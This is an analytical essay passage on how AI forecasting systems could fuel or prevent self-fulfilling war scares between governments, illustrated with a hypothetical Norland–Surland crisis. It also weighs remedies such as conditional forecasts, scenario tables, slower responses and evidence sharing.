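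Two governments that use the same AI system may make the same mistake, which is less likely when each relies on its own analysts. This is a concern partly because Baliga and Sjöström's model has a single outcome when governments differ widely in how willing they are to fight, but can have several when many of them are alike. If the thresholds in the Norland example were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the only fixed point would be 0.17, and every first forecast would move towards it. If all governments took advice from one system and their thresholds narrowed to between 0.45 and 0.55, each extra percentage point in the forecast would lead almost 9 percent more of the governments to strike.

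But sharing a system can reduce false alarms. Suppose a system forecasts 0.90 by mistake in 5 percent of crises and 0.02 in the rest. At least one government is wrongly alarmed in 5 percent of crises if both use this system, and in almost 10 percent if each has its own and the mistakes are unrelated. One alarmed government is enough to start a war, so the overall chance of war is about 9 percent with a shared system and 12 percent with separate ones. Brenner expects governments to have many competing systems, which would make shared mistakes less likely but wouldn't make each system less likely to be wrong.

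A forecast is easiest to manipulate near an unstable fixed point. An outsider who wanted a war between Norland and Surland would only have to move the first forecast from 0.50 to 0.56, and a few faked photographs of troop trains might do that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's leading AI systems. It also warns that leaders who do not recognise this may rely on those systems too heavily in a crisis.

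In *Fomenting conflict*, Szydlowski finds a limit to this kind of manipulation. In the model, a third party tries to keep two sides fighting by revealing facts about their relative strength. It has to alternate good and bad news about each side so that neither looks too strong. News that encourages one side to fight on discourages the other, which can end the conflict early and leave the manipulator worse off. The finding applies to wars already under way. A manipulator who wants to start a war does not face this difficulty, because a forecast of attack frightens both sides at once.

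An AI forecaster may also be safer than an analyst. Rendall and colleagues list arguments that AI could help to monitor arms control agreements and might be less subject to the emotions and mental shortcuts behind many misjudgments. The KGB officers in London sent Moscow alarms they did not believe because they wanted to please their superiors. An AI system can be biased too, but its users can run it again without a suspect report and see how much the estimate changes, which they can't do with an analyst who has already read the report.

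An AI forecaster can also correct itself quickly, which helps in a spiral because the correction needed grows each round. When the forecast in the right-hand column of the table is 0.56, lowering it by 3 points brings it below 0.533, and it then falls towards peace. One round later the correction has to be 6 points, then 13, then 28. If Surland can show on the first day that its trains were carrying grain, a fast system may stop a spiral that a slower one would not.

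How often AI would misread a situation is disputed. Brenner recalls that CIA analysts, lacking photographs, concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba because it had never done anything like that before. He thinks a system that had learned only from history would tend to make the same mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's argument that a system built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

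### The case that better forecasts prevent wars

Fearon's bargaining model suggests that a good forecaster could help prevent wars. In the valley example, Surland's costs of war fell without Norland noticing. A forecaster that both governments trusted could tell Norland that it now had to give up 0.04 of the valley to avoid a war.

The same reasoning applies to fear. The forecaster in the Norland example has no information about the particular governments it describes. Suppose a better one could examine a government and flag 90 percent of those that are determined to strike, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. Of 1,000 governments, 20 are determined to strike, and it flags 18 of these along with 49 others. It can tell the neighbours of the 933 it has cleared that the chance of an unprovoked attack is about 0.2 percent. For a flagged government the chance of such an attack is 27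 percent, which is still below the threshold for striking first of every neighbour that has one.

Making the forecaster even more accurate could make things worse. If it wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent governments, it flags about 10 of them along with the same 18 determined ones. The chance that a flagged government will attack is now 64 percent. About three quarters of neighbours would strike first on reading that, and an innocent government that knew this would have good reason to strike before they did. The more accurate system therefore flags fewer innocent governments but puts those few in far more danger. It also gives the neighbours of the 18 determined governments a warning strong enough to act on. Whether the change is better overall depends on how much the victims of a real attack gain from such a warning.

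The bargaining argument also has limits. Information cannot create a border that both governments will keep when the advantage of striking first is too large, and it cannot stop a rising state from breaking its promises later. The two sides also have to believe the same forecast. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power, and both may go to war expecting to win.

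Removing uncertainty can even encourage a country to arm. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjostrom study a small country that refuses inspections so that a larger one cannot tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. They find that this doubt gives the small country some of the protection the weapons would, so it has less reason to build them. An AI forecaster that could tell whether the country had the weapons would remove that protection. A country without them might then build them, though Baliga and Sjostrom add that doubt does not always protect it from attack.

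### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to replace the single number with a separate forecast for each action the government might take. In Norland's summer of mobilization, a system that reported both the 10 percent chance of war without the call-ups and the 40 percent chance with them would show the cabinet that its precaution makes war more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) provides the basis for this by treating the release of a forecast as an intervention with its own effects, like a treatment in a medical trial.

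The two numbers are hard to find. If a system always gives the same forecast in the same circumstances, nobody can separate the forecast's effect from that of the circumstances. Researchers would have to vary the forecasts at random to learn how governments respond, and no government would allow that in a real crisis. It is also impossible to check both halves of a conditional forecast, because Norland either calls up its reservists or does not. Even perfect conditional forecasts would leave a coordination problem, since Norland would still have to guess which number Surland was acting on.

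The American board that reviewed the 1983 war scare proposed a second approach, which is to report several scenarios and weight each by the harm that could come from wrongly dismissing it. This helps with self-fulfilling forecasts because a single forecast, such as the 0.90 in the Norland example, can combine two very different kinds of neighbour.

| Surland's position | Share of governments | What Norland does by treating it as an attacker |
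|---|---|---|
| Will strike whatever Norland does | 2% | Gains some protection |
| Will strike only if it expects to be struck | 88% | Starts a war that reassurance could have prevented |
| Will never strike | 10% | Attacks a harmless neighbour |

A cabinet that saw this table would be much slower to strike than one that saw only "90 percent". But the split depends on knowing why Surland is preparing, a question analysts could not settle about the Soviet Union in 1984. A hurried minister may also mistake a large weight beside "planned attack" for a large probability, which would push the forecast up at the worst moment. An adviser should therefore show the probability and the harm in separate columns.

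Slowing the tempo does not change where the fixed points are. A forecaster that moved only halfway towards each new count would still go from 0.56 to 0.90, but it would take a few more rounds. The delay leaves time to find out about the grain trains while a correction of 3 points is still enough. RSIS's commentary suggests a way to gain that time without giving up much. Before acting on an AI warning, a government should ask whether others can see the response, whether the government can undo it, whether it creates commitments, and whether it closes off other options. A cabinet can order more satellite photographs at once without alarming anybody, and wait a day before it recalls reservists. Phua accepts that even that delay would be too dangerous in some crises, as it would be against the 2 percent who strike whatever happens.

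The remaining remedy is to show the rival the evidence. In the example with two separate systems and unrelated false alarms, the chance of war was 12 percent. If the governments compared their forecasts and ignored any alarm that only one system had raised, that chance would fall to about 4 percent without any improvement to either system. Almost all of the remaining risk would come from governments that were going to strike anyway.

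The rule is open to abuse, because a government planning an attack would always report that its own system had detected nothing. Each side's report would be more convincing if it included the underlying evidence, such as photographs of its own railway yards, which the other side could check against its satellite images. An attacker would have to fake that evidence or withhold it, and either would risk exposure. But sharing evidence also reveals what a country's sensors can detect. Norland might lose a source it needed in the next crisis, so its intelligence service would probably object even if its cabinet were willing.
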